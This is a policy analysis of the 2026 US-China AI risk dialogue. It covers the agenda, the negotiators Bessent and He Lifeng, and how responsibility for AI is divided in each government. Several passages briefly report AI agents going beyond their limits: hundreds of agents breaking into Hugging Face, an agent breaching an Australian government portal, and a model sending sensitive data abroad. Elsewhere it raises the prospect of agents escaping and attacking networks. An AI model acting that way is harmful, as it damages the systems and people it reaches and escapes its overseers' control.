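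The remarks can be reconciled, because Trump appears to object to international bodies and costly rules but not, in principle, to a bargain between two presidents. That would still be a change from September, when he wanted to leave the technology where it was. WGCU connects the change to a growing number of technology outages at home, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. If domestic pressure explains the change, his interest in guardrails could fade as the outages subside.

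Xi's sentence in the Chinese account is compatible with everything the Americans claimed about Shenzhen, but it does not confirm any of it.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said in his speech that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. This fits The Korea Times's assumption that the leaders' meeting would itself be the exchange promised for November.

Accounts of Shenzhen from Xinhua, WGCU and VOA mention no separate session of the dialogue and include no list of participants, agenda, or text on testing or incidents. Officials may have met without announcing it, since Bessent was due to travel to China with Trump and his usual counterpart is He Lifeng. But governments that want credit for a dialogue usually publicise its sessions, as both did within a day of the Geneva talks.

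The most likely explanation is that the two governments counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, as they had apparently done with the New York trade talks. If so, they kept their promise with the least possible effort. Otherwise, they missed their own deadline. Either way, there is no public sign that technical experts from the two countries had met under the new dialogue by the end of November.

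Wu Xinbo, who directs international studies at Fudan University, made a similar point more politely. He told Global Times that the presidents had already reached consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now put it into practice (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September the leaders said they intended to attend each other's summits, and a Reuters report on Bessent's speech, published in The Straits Times, described a fourth meeting as expected. No public agenda for AI in Miami had appeared by late November. The date creates some pressure, because the September extension of the tariff truce moved its expiry only two months, from 10 November to January, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Miami may therefore be the leaders' last meeting before the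 truce ends, and tariffs could easily crowd out AI.

### What is on the agenda

Officials have never published an agenda for the dialogue, but their remarks over the year point to a few subjects, each of which raises a practical difficulty.

**Non-state actors.** Bessent's aim in May was to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models. How hard this is depends on whether a model is open or closed. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't disable those copies. A closed model stays on the developer's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can cut them off. Anthropic could disable its two models worldwide in the summer because they were closed.

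Many leading Chinese developers publish open models, while the strongest American models are closed. A strict rule about keeping models from non-state actors would therefore burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Beijing might see such a rule as another American attempt to hold back its industry, even if the danger was real.

Bessent has made this conversation harder. According to Frudd, he told CNBC after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. That is inaccurate. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent that breached the Australian government portal was also OpenAI's. Chinese officials could answer that the best-documented recent cases came from an American company.

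The exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent expects could be modest. Each side might explain how it checks whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, without handing over the model or the results. Such checks matter most for open models, because developers cannot undo their release. A detailed test for dangerous knowledge also reveals what the testers consider dangerous, so sharing general methods would be safer than sharing the actual questions.

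**Incidents.** The promised channel is the only part of the agenda that both governments have put in writing, though still without defining an incident.

Xi raised human control of AI in Washington and Shenzhen, and Bessent included human judgment in his speech. Human control is the easiest subject to agree on in general terms, because hardly any government would oppose it publicly.

### What the talks leave out

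The two governments are not discussing a slowdown in AI development. Trump ruled it out before and after the Washington summit, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States must stay ahead. Calls for a slowdown were common at the time. AI industry leaders had been warning about the technology's dangers before the September summit, and in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She addressed her demand to Congress. The dialogue would be the wrong place for it as long as both governments want their companies to advance quickly.

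The American side also says that export controls are outside the AI talks. In practice the two subjects are barely separate, because Bessent and He are also trade negotiators and can discuss chips and AI risk on the same day. Beijing still objects to the controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, and in Shenzhen Xi asked the two countries to address each other's concerns on economic and trade matters. According to the Chinese account, Xi did not link this request to AI. That is a small change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation raised the complaint in the AI meeting.

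Experts who spoke to VOA after the September summit did not expect talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. The remaining agenda is narrow, but it includes steps the two governments could take without much mutual trust.

### Whether to talk at all

In May Bessent defended the talks by saying that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was in the lead. He doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. This answers critics who fear that talking to a rival means making concessions, since the stronger side can decline any proposal it dislikes.

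Chinese state media and commentators attributed the same talks to American weakness. Washington wanted to talk, according to Asia Times's July summary of their view, because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Each side could therefore tell its own public that the other needed the talks. This makes talks easier to start, because neither leader looks as if he is giving in.

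Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the US lead, and the United States has little reason to accept limits that would let China catch up. McGuire concludes that the modest September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree to.

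His view also shows a weakness in Bessent's argument. If the talks depend on an American lead, they become harder to defend as the lead shrinks, even though criminals and runaway agents would be just as dangerous. A better argument is that, whichever country is ahead, neither government can deal alone with some of these dangers, such as an agent that escapes in one country and breaks into computers in the other.

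The Chinese commentators also objected that Washington would keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. They were right, as the November rules showed. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. But Washington had regularly added controls since 2022, so the latest ones hardly prove that the offer to talk was a trick. Xi called for closer coordination on AI three days after the rules came out. He evidently thought talking was worthwhile even without relief from chip controls, or at least that refusing to talk would not bring relief any sooner.

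A sceptic could also say that the talks achieve too little to matter. In six months, the two governments produced a name, a promise of a channel and several remarks to journalists. McGuire, who expects little from the talks, still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks of advanced systems and can build confidence between them. That confidence would be useful in an emergency, because officials who have already met can reach each other faster and may have some sense of whether to believe what they hear. But building it requires the same people to meet repeatedly, and Geneva was only one meeting.

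Triolo's suggestion from July may be the most practical test of whether the talks are worthwhile. Officials who agree on what a frontier model is can go on to discuss which models need testing. Without shared definitions, American and Chinese officials could both endorse "guardrails" or "human control" and later discover that they meant different things. Writing definitions requires technical staff and several meetings, but it would not require either country to slow down or give up any chips.

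## The American negotiators

Scott Bessent had been negotiating with China about trade for a year before AI was on the agenda. In May 2025 he helped reach a deal in Switzerland that rolled back tariff increases of more than 100 percent for 90 days, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S.-China talks ‘a bit stalled'*. That September he and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met a Chinese team under He Lifeng for almost six hours in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *US-China Talks Head Into Second Day Focused on Trade, TikTok* (2025). The three men spoke by video in December, when the two sides said they would "expand the list of areas for cooperation", Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported. They spoke again in July 2026 to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. In a statement to Axios about that call,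 Bessent mentioned rare earths, farm purchases and the new trade boards (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026).

### How AI came to the Treasury

The administration says it chose Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, for his China experience. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, quote a senior official who called Bessent and Greer "the point guys on China" and said it therefore made sense for Bessent to lead. The official did not mention any knowledge of AI.

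Before the Beijing summit in May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bessent was likely to head an American delegation if talks went ahead, according to *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*. Beijing had not yet picked anyone. The trade channel had already dealt with a technology dispute at the Madrid talks, which covered the video app TikTok and the national security questions around its Chinese owner, ByteDance.

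The White House post most relevant to the talks was vacant. David Sacks, a technology investor, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press calls AI "czar". His term ended in March 2026, according to BTC-ECHO's *Scott Bessent als KI-Zar?*, and Trump did not replace him until October.

By the spring Bessent was also dealing with one of the dangers that the talks were supposed to cover. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure that they fixed such weaknesses, and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the Mythos announcement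 the turning point in the effort to restart talks with China.

Still, the trade team is the better explanation, because Greer also attended the AI talks in New York and had no comparable role in AI policy. When the two presented the results that evening, Bessent compared warnings about AI incidents to "any cross-border activity" in which more openness helps, Frudd reported. At the same presentation, Greer announced that the Board of Trade was ready to start work.

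### What Bessent brings

Trump trusts him with many jobs. The Standard's *US Treasury secretary could take on AI czar role, source says* lists a major overhaul of trade policy, negotiations with Ukraine over minerals and temporary leadership of the consumer finance regulator. In September 2026 he was also acting commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, while his department led an economic campaign to isolate Iran. An official with this much access can get a quick answer from the president, but he is unlikely to have several days to negotiate details such as the definition of an AI incident.

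Bessent's access does not let him settle much alone. In New York, the negotiators were preparing a framework that Trump could give a "thumbs up or thumbs down" before the summit, according to Anews' *US, China hold economic talks in New York* (2026). Bessent has worked this way from the start. When the trade talks slowed in May 2025, he said publicly that Trump and Xi would have to speak to each other.

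His second asset is that he knows He Lifeng. In New York the full delegations met first, and then the ministers held private one-on-one sessions, which suit a subject on which either side may have something embarrassing to admit. But Bessent and He also know from experience that the other side has a mixed record of keeping its promises promptly. The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026) reported that a senior American official complained just before the New York talks that China had not restored the flow of critical minerals as promised.

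Bessent also has standing with the AI companies. Curi and Caputo report that he helped repair Anthropic's relations with the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Their sources described him as someone the private sector trusts. In June he was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a G7 press conference about common AI standards. Gold and Talcott (2026) say in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* that he has long played "a central role" in the administration's AI policy.

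His views on risk are a little more cautious than Trump's. He told Axios that the administration wanted "safe acceleration" and needed to worry more about defending critical systems (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). When asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down," but he left that decision to the companies. He had taken the same position at a House of Representatives hearing in September, adding that companies should be liable for what they build.

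Bessent believes he has an argument that persuades Beijing. He told Axios that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were, and cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If Chinese officials see it the same way, they have their own reason to want safeguards, which helps a negotiator more than telling them about American worries. But this is Bessent's account of Chinese thinking, and he has an interest in presenting the talks as something China needs.

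### What he cannot promise

Bessent has no authority over the chips that China most wants to discuss. In May he told CNBC that he knew nothing about approvals to sell Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers and that the Commerce Department would decide on them. He cannot loosen a licence in return for a Chinese promise on safety or prevent a new restriction during the talks.

The government's main centre for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also outside his department. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. If American and Chinese specialists compare how they test models, the Americans with the most relevant experience work for Lutnick.

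The Defense Department would have to carry out the understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced after Shenzhen, because the armed forces answer to the defense secretary.

He also cannot easily make commitments on behalf of American AI companies. He told Axios that government reviews of new models are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to step in if a company presses ahead despite safety concerns. According to The Indian Express' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, American officials considered before the New York talks asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and to share information that could prevent cyberattacks. The idea may have appealed to them because the government has few legal powers over its own companies and would have to do little under such an arrangement.

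In June, the administration used an export control order against two of Anthropic's models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Lutnick's Commerce Department is responsible for such orders. If He Lifeng asked for a guarantee that an American company would hold back a dangerous model, Bessent would have to go to Trump, Lutnick or the company.

The Treasury runs American financial sanctions, so it can freeze the assets of foreign hacking groups and make it harder for them to receive money. It also has close contacts with banks, which are obvious targets for AI-assisted crime. Bessent's department is therefore best equipped for the part of the agenda that deals with criminals and other non-state actors.

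### Who holds the rest of the subject

Responsibility for AI is spread across the American government, and most of the officials who share it have no known part in the talks.

| Official or body | Responsibility | Known part in the 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Economic talks with China, sanctions, bank security | Leads the American side |
| Jamieson Greer, trade representative | Tariffs and market access | Joined the New York talks |
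| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Export licences for chips, trade blacklist | None |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce | Testing of advanced models | None |
| Marco Rubio, State | Diplomacy | None |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science office | Science and technology policy | Possible participant in September, never confirmed |
| Jay Clayton, Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of AI policy at home | None |
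| Defense Department | Military use of AI | None |

Lutnick does conduct AI diplomacy elsewhere. He led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, while Bessent prepared for the talks with China. Kratsios also met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, there and afterwards called the meeting "great". One of Reuters' sources said both men might attend the September dialogue, but no later account of the New York talks mentions either of them.

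Kratsios and Yin would have been a natural pair for a technical discussion, but Kratsios might have made it more hostile. In June he accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from one of Anthropic's models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. American officials wanted to raise that complaint in the talks anyway, according to the same Reuters report.

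Rubio's absence is the clearest change from 2024, when the State Department shared the lead. His only reported contribution on AI and China was to side with Bessent on chips.

### The AI "czar"

For a few days in September it seemed that Bessent might also take charge of domestic AI policy. On 19 September Trump said that he would appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI force". Three days later Gold and Talcott reported that Bessent was becoming a frontrunner for the post. According to BTC-ECHO, the others under discussion were Kratsios, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and former venture capital manager Scott Kupor.

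On 25 September, the day the White House announced the new dialogue, Trump ended speculation that Bessent would become his AI czar. Trump wrote that Bessent did not want the job and was doing too well at the Treasury to move, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*. If Bessent had accepted, he would have both negotiated with China and coordinated the policy that any deal depended on, but he would have had even less time for either task.

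On 4 October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". According to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Kupor, who now runs the federal personnel office. Trump did not name anyone from the Treasury, the Commerce Department or the State Department.

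Clayton is a lawyer who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term and became intelligence chief in August 2026. He once led his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. His priority is to keep ahead of China, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

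No public account places Clayton in the talks with China. In his written mandate, Trump asked the force to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include foreign governments. Two weeks later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the group as concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

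Because the force is separate from the talks, Bessent is discussing AI risk with China before his own government has finished assessing the risks. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027, after the Miami summit and the scheduled end of the tariff truce.

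Clayton's job overseeing intelligence agencies may eventually matter more to the dialogue than his role as czar. If Beijing warned Washington that an AI system had escaped and attacked American networks by accident, those agencies would do much of the work of judging whether the warning was true. Clayton could oversee that work without negotiating with He Lifeng himself, as long as he learned quickly what Beijing had reported.

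### Who does the detailed work

Neither government has said who leads the working-level talks on the American side. Before the New York talks, Curi and Caputo and Greer's office both mentioned possible working-level meetings the following Monday, but neither named any attendees. Reuters could not identify the other participants either. The meeting itself was also hard to confirm in advance. In early September, about two weeks before Bessent and He met, a White House official told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting" in the middle of the month.

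Technical staff may well have been present, since delegations normally include people the press never names. Their absence from press reports is therefore weak evidence that they did not attend. However, the White House named its leads and the departments involved for the Geneva round, and it has published nothing similar for the 2026 dialogue.

The Shenzhen talks were also planned as a meeting between ministers. Bessent was due to see He on the sidelines of the summit to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. The two ministers could usefully agree that experts should compare testing standards, but they could not do the comparison themselves.

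### The quarrel over Megaspeed

In November a dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over Megaspeed International gave a rare view of how much influence the lead negotiator has over other departments. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of passing some of them to China, which the company denies. Bessent wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that face extra restrictions on receiving American goods.

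Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that the State Department, the Defense Department and Greer's office agreed with him, and that his deputy had been pressing the case for months. But "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room the week before, and Lutnick had made no commitments, Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* reported, citing CNN. Lutnick's department had not added any company to the list in more than a year.

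Trump at first declined to take sides. He said that one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He conceded that Lutnick might have delayed the listing but said Lutnick had done so to avoid trouble with Beijing, and he ruled out firing him. Hours before the presidential party left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued its wider restrictions on chips and remote computing. The Los Angeles Times called this a defeat for Lutnick.

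The result is weaker evidence of Bessent's power than it looks. For months, four parts of the government had failed to get a fifth to act. Megaspeed then became part of a scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign and wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of large technology companies in one day. The administration acted once the scandal had Trump's attention, and it might still not have acted if the markets had stayed calm.

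The episode showed that Bessent cannot speak for the Commerce Department, even with most of the cabinet behind him. A Chinese negotiator who wants a promise about chips or model testing therefore has good reason to ask for Trump's word as well. Bessent is also unlikely to offer chips in exchange for cooperation on safety, because he wanted tighter limits than the department that writes them. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that work on AI risks would not come "at the expense of actions that he sees as necessary" for national security.

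Lutnick and Bessent quarrelled over how hard to press China on chips. Lutnick has not publicly criticised the AI dialogue, so the quarrel does not show that the cabinet disagrees about it. But Bessent has just embarrassed Lutnick on television, and the dialogue will soon need the testing staff in Lutnick's department.

### A cabinet secretary or a team of specialists

The Biden administration's team, led from the National Security Council and the State Department, had an advantage in coordination. The council's job is to bring departments together, and its staff can call in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department without belonging to any of them. Bessent runs only one department and, as the Megaspeed affair showed, has to persuade the others or wait for the president.

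Another reason MacCarthy and Schonander prefer specialists is that they do not think the talks should be a negotiation. They want each side to explain how it finds and reduces specific dangers, without asking for anything in return, and they want the same experts to meet regularly. Trade negotiators are used to making concessions only in exchange for others. A Treasury secretary who also negotiates over soybeans and tariffs may find it hard to share information about AI safety without bargaining, and so may his Chinese counterpart.

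But the specialists of 2024 met their Chinese counterparts only once, and the two groups had no other business to bring them together again. Bessent and He have to keep meeting about tariffs and minerals, and they can add AI to the agenda each time. Bessent also had a brief exchange on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting in early September. Bessent and He's rank helps too, because senior officials below them would have struggled to get both presidents to approve an incident channel within days.

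As a cabinet secretary, Bessent also has to defend the talks publicly before Congress, whereas National Security Council staff rarely testify. This may matter if the talks produce anything controversial, because opinion in the Senate does not follow party lines. In May, the Republican James Lankford supported the talks. Among the Democrats, Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details, and Richard Blumenthal feared they would lead to theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*.

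On balance, Bessent's position has worked better for starting the dialogue, but the 2024 model looks better suited to what should come next. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend combining the two by sending senior officials together with technical experts from the relevant agencies. Bessent could do this and keep the lead, but he would need to name a deputy for AI and borrow professional model testers. Borrowing the testers would require Lutnick's agreement or an order from Trump.

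## The Chinese negotiators

A government title is a fair guide to what an American official can decide, but a poorer one in China, where standing in the Communist Party counts for more than a government post. He Lifeng is one of four vice premiers, the deputies to the head of the government, but his seat on the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, matters more. It puts him above nearly all the ministers whose departments deal with AI.

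### How rank works

The Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, formally elects the Politburo. The current Politburo had 24 members when it took office in 2022, and seven of them form the Standing Committee, led by Xi. The government, or State Council, carries out what these bodies decide. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, and each vice premier oversees a group of ministries.

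Party and government rank do not always match. A foreign minister is formally junior to a vice premier. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who prepared the Geneva round with Jake Sullivan, also had a Politburo seat, so Vice Premier He Lifeng could not simply have overruled him.

Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders. If the commerce and science ministries disagree, someone senior to both has to settle the dispute, which is much of a vice premier's job. His authority is strongest over the ministries assigned to him. For anything else, he needs a colleague's consent or a decision from his superiors.

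A vice premier formally reports to the premier, but Xi decides policy on relations with the United States because he chairs the Party commissions for foreign affairs, the economy and cyberspace. Much like Bessent, He Lifeng can therefore take a proposal to the one person who can approve it, but he cannot promise much before doing so.

### He Lifeng

He Lifeng, who is 71, spent his early career in Fujian province. In the 1980s he worked for the Xiamen city government while Xi was a vice mayor there. From 2017 to 2023 he ran the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. He joined the Politburo in October 2022, became a vice premier in March 2023 and took over the economic talks with Washington from Liu He. He also runs the office that prepares economic decisions for one of Xi's Party commissions.

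China specialists usually count He Lifeng among Xi's long-standing allies. Outsiders can't check how close two Chinese leaders are, but his appointments are public. Under Xi, he has run the planning agency, joined the Politburo and led the trade talks with China's main rival. These appointments are better evidence of Xi's trust than stories about their years in Xiamen.

He has negotiated with Bessent many times. The September meeting in New York was the eighth round of the current trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Several of the contacts between rounds were tense. The Star's *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026) reported that on 30 April, two weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, each man complained about the other side's trade policies. On 6 November the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about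 new American restrictions, then agreed with Bessent and Greer to make more use of the consultations, according to Xinhua. Both times, the presidents met as planned a few weeks later.

The November call weakens the case that He Lifeng is China's AI negotiator. The Chinese summary does not mention AI, even though the governments had promised another exchange on AI that month and Bessent was about to give a speech on the subject. The three officials may well have discussed AI, because such summaries leave things out, but Beijing evidently saw no need to publicise it.

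Nothing in his career suggests technical knowledge of AI. But the planning agency has a large role in China's technology industries and supported the Chinese delegation in 2024, so he has probably dealt with the economic side of AI. He would need help with questions such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

He Lifeng's age may matter sooner than his lack of expertise. The Party holds its next congress in the autumn of 2027, and leaders over 68 have usually retired at congresses, though Xi has made exceptions. If He follows the custom, he will lose his Politburo seat within a year or so and the vice premiership the following spring. A dialogue that relies on his relationship with Bessent would then need a new Chinese lead, as the 2024 talks lost their American leads.

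### Li Chenggang's new title

On 20 September, the day of the New York talks, the State Council appointed Li Chenggang China's international trade representative. Gulf News' *Bessent hails progress as Trump-Xi summit looms over trade and tech tensions* reports that he attended the all-day meeting and calls his new post "top-level". *China asciende a su negociador comercial en plenas conversaciones con EE.UU* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE, treats the appointment as a promotion from vice minister to the rank of minister.

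Li had already held ministerial rank since the spring of 2025 as the commerce ministry's own international trade representative, according to Global Times' *Li Chenggang appointed as China's international trade representative at ministerial level*. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that his title now refers to the People's Republic of China instead of the commerce ministry. The same State Council list, published by the business outlet Yicai, named Ling Ji as his deputy with a matching national title. Beijing therefore seems to have raised the status of the whole office.

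The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily saw two benefits: Li can more easily bring ministries to a common position, and he is more clearly the equal of the American trade representative. The second is straightforward, because Jamieson Greer speaks for the United States and not for one department. The first is more doubtful, because Li's rank has not changed and he still cannot give orders to the science or industry minister. But he can ask for their cooperation on behalf of the country, which is harder to refuse than a request from the commerce ministry, and He Lifeng's backing helps.

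Li is a trade lawyer with degrees from Peking University and the University of Hamburg. He spent years in the commerce ministry's fair trade and treaty departments and served as ambassador to the World Trade Organization from 2021. This career prepared him well to draft a text that two suspicious governments can both sign, but not to decide which AI incidents it should cover. His new title refers only to trade, and the timing of his appointment fits an ordinary trade summit at least as well as a new role in AI.

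Li is also "a close aide" to his superior, He Lifeng, according to investingLive (2025), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The report came as China was about to send Li to Washington in August 2025 for talks with Greer's deputies and Treasury officials. Bessent later called Li "unhinged" and accused him of turning up in Washington uninvited, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report of planned meetings. The commerce ministry called Bessent's claims baseless, according to EFE.

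Beijing kept Li on the team after the quarrel and gave him a grander title while Bessent was in the room. That may have been a small show of defiance, or the State Council may have thought he was good at his job. The two men still worked together in Paris in March 2026 and again in New York.

### Liao Min and the other candidates

On 6 May, before He Lifeng emerged as the Chinese lead, the Wall Street Journal reported that a more junior official, vice finance minister Liao Min, had been involved in discussions about setting up a channel for AI talks. Digital Watch's summary of the article, *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, says Washington was still waiting for Beijing to designate a counterpart to Bessent. Reuters said in *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* that it could not immediately verify the story.

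A week later, a source briefed on China's approach told the Reuters correspondent Laurie Chen that Beijing had proposed a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and Liao. This is compatible with the earlier report, because a government can suggest a name without formally appointing anyone. But the claim that China proposed Liao as lead rests on one anonymous source, and Beijing has never confirmed it.

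Liao would have been a logical choice in one respect, since the finance ministry is the Treasury's normal counterpart. But Liao is a vice minister, two grades below a vice premier, while Bessent is a cabinet secretary. Beijing might have wanted Liao to run the dialogue day to day under someone more senior, or started at a lower level and raised it once both presidents had endorsed the talks.

In July, China had not yet decided which officials to send, or from which ministries. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, reported that Chinese authorities would deliberate for another month. Liao spoke to a senior Treasury official on 24 August. The finance ministry's announcement, carried by Yicai, listed the world economy and financial cooperation in the G20 and APEC as topics, but did not mention AI.

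By early September the candidates ranked much higher. A source told Reuters that He Lifeng could lead the Chinese side but Beijing might consider alternatives such as Ding Xuexiang, according to The Korea Times. Ding is also a vice premier, but he sits on the Standing Committee, one level above He Lifeng, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors.

He Lifeng led the delegation in the end. No public document shows that Beijing formally appointed or rejected Liao, or that Ding was asked to take the job or turned it down. Reports of the New York talks by Xinhua, Gulf News and EFE do not name Liao or Ding as participants, though Liao or other experts could have attended unnoticed. It is also unknown who represented China in any AI discussion alongside the Shenzhen summit.

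### Who is responsible for AI in Beijing

China divides responsibility for AI among at least as many bodies as the United States does. The table shows what each body does and whether there is public evidence that it took part in the 2026 talks.

| Official or body | Responsibility | Known part in the 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng, vice premier | Economic and financial policy, trade talks with Washington | Led the Chinese side in New York |
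| Li Chenggang and the commerce ministry | Trade negotiations, China's own export controls | Li attended in New York; the ministry reported on the AI talks |
| Liao Min, finance ministry | Financial diplomacy | Reported in the preparations in May; nothing confirmed since |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Science, technology and AI policy | Possible lead in September, never confirmed |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy, including AI talks with other countries | Speaks publicly about the dialogue |
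| Science ministry | Research policy and funding | Minister a possible participant, never confirmed |
| Industry ministry | AI industry and technical standards | None |
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules for chatbots and online content | None |
| Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office | Foreign policy decisions for Xi | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Research and contacts with foreign safety institutes | None |
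| The armed forces | Military use of AI | None |

The Cyberspace Administration is probably the most important agency missing from the talks, as far as the public record shows. Companies have to register their public chatbots with it, so it has direct experience of making developers change a model. Shortly before the New York talks, it warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to The Korea Times, which is close to what Bessent says about runaway agents. The agency is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs, so He Lifeng can't treat it as just another ministry under his command.

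The State Council replaced one of the agency's deputy directors and appointed a new vice industry minister the same day it gave Li his title. The agency and the industry ministry will have to carry out much of whatever China promises on AI. There is no sign that the appointments were related to the talks, and the list also included officials for tobacco and traditional medicine.

The science ministry represents China on AI elsewhere. One of its vice ministers was due to lead a large delegation, including the heads of several research institutes, to an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. So Beijing does send technical people abroad when the subject is AI alone.

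Ding Xuexiang handles the wider diplomatic effort. In October he discussed AI's development and governance with foreign business leaders, including Tim Cook, and asked them to support the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) does not mention the dialogue with Washington, although the two presidents had announced it less than three weeks earlier. Most likely, Ding oversees AI policy and China's international projects while He Lifeng negotiates with the Americans. If so, any detailed commitment on Chinese models will need Ding's support, or at least an order from Xi.

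The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in early 2025, is the closest China has to a counterpart of the American testing centre. It is a network of universities and research institutes, not a government regulator. It could supply experts who know how Chinese developers test their models, but it could not make commitments for the government.

He Lifeng has no authority over the armed forces either. They answer to the Central Military Commission, another body under Xi, so neither lead negotiator has the authority to carry out the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

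Rush Doshi, who negotiated on AI for the Biden administration, complained that Beijing had limited what the earlier talks could achieve by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency (The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*). By that standard, the change in 2026 is only half an improvement, because the team that replaced the diplomats is far more powerful but also has no special knowledge of AI. According to Chen's July report, the Chinese themselves wanted "technical discussions" rather than political talks. If so, neither government chose a lead negotiator suited to such discussions.

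### Why Beijing chose He Lifeng

The charitable explanation for the choice of He Lifeng is that Xi cares enough about AI to assign it to someone he trusts. A director-general led the Chinese side in Geneva, the press first named a vice minister for the 2026 talks, and He Lifeng, a vice premier with a Politburo seat, went to New York. Three sources told Reuters that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks beforehand and saw them as a major result of the September summit. He Lifeng can get several ministries to cooperate and get an answer from Xi, which no director-general could have done.

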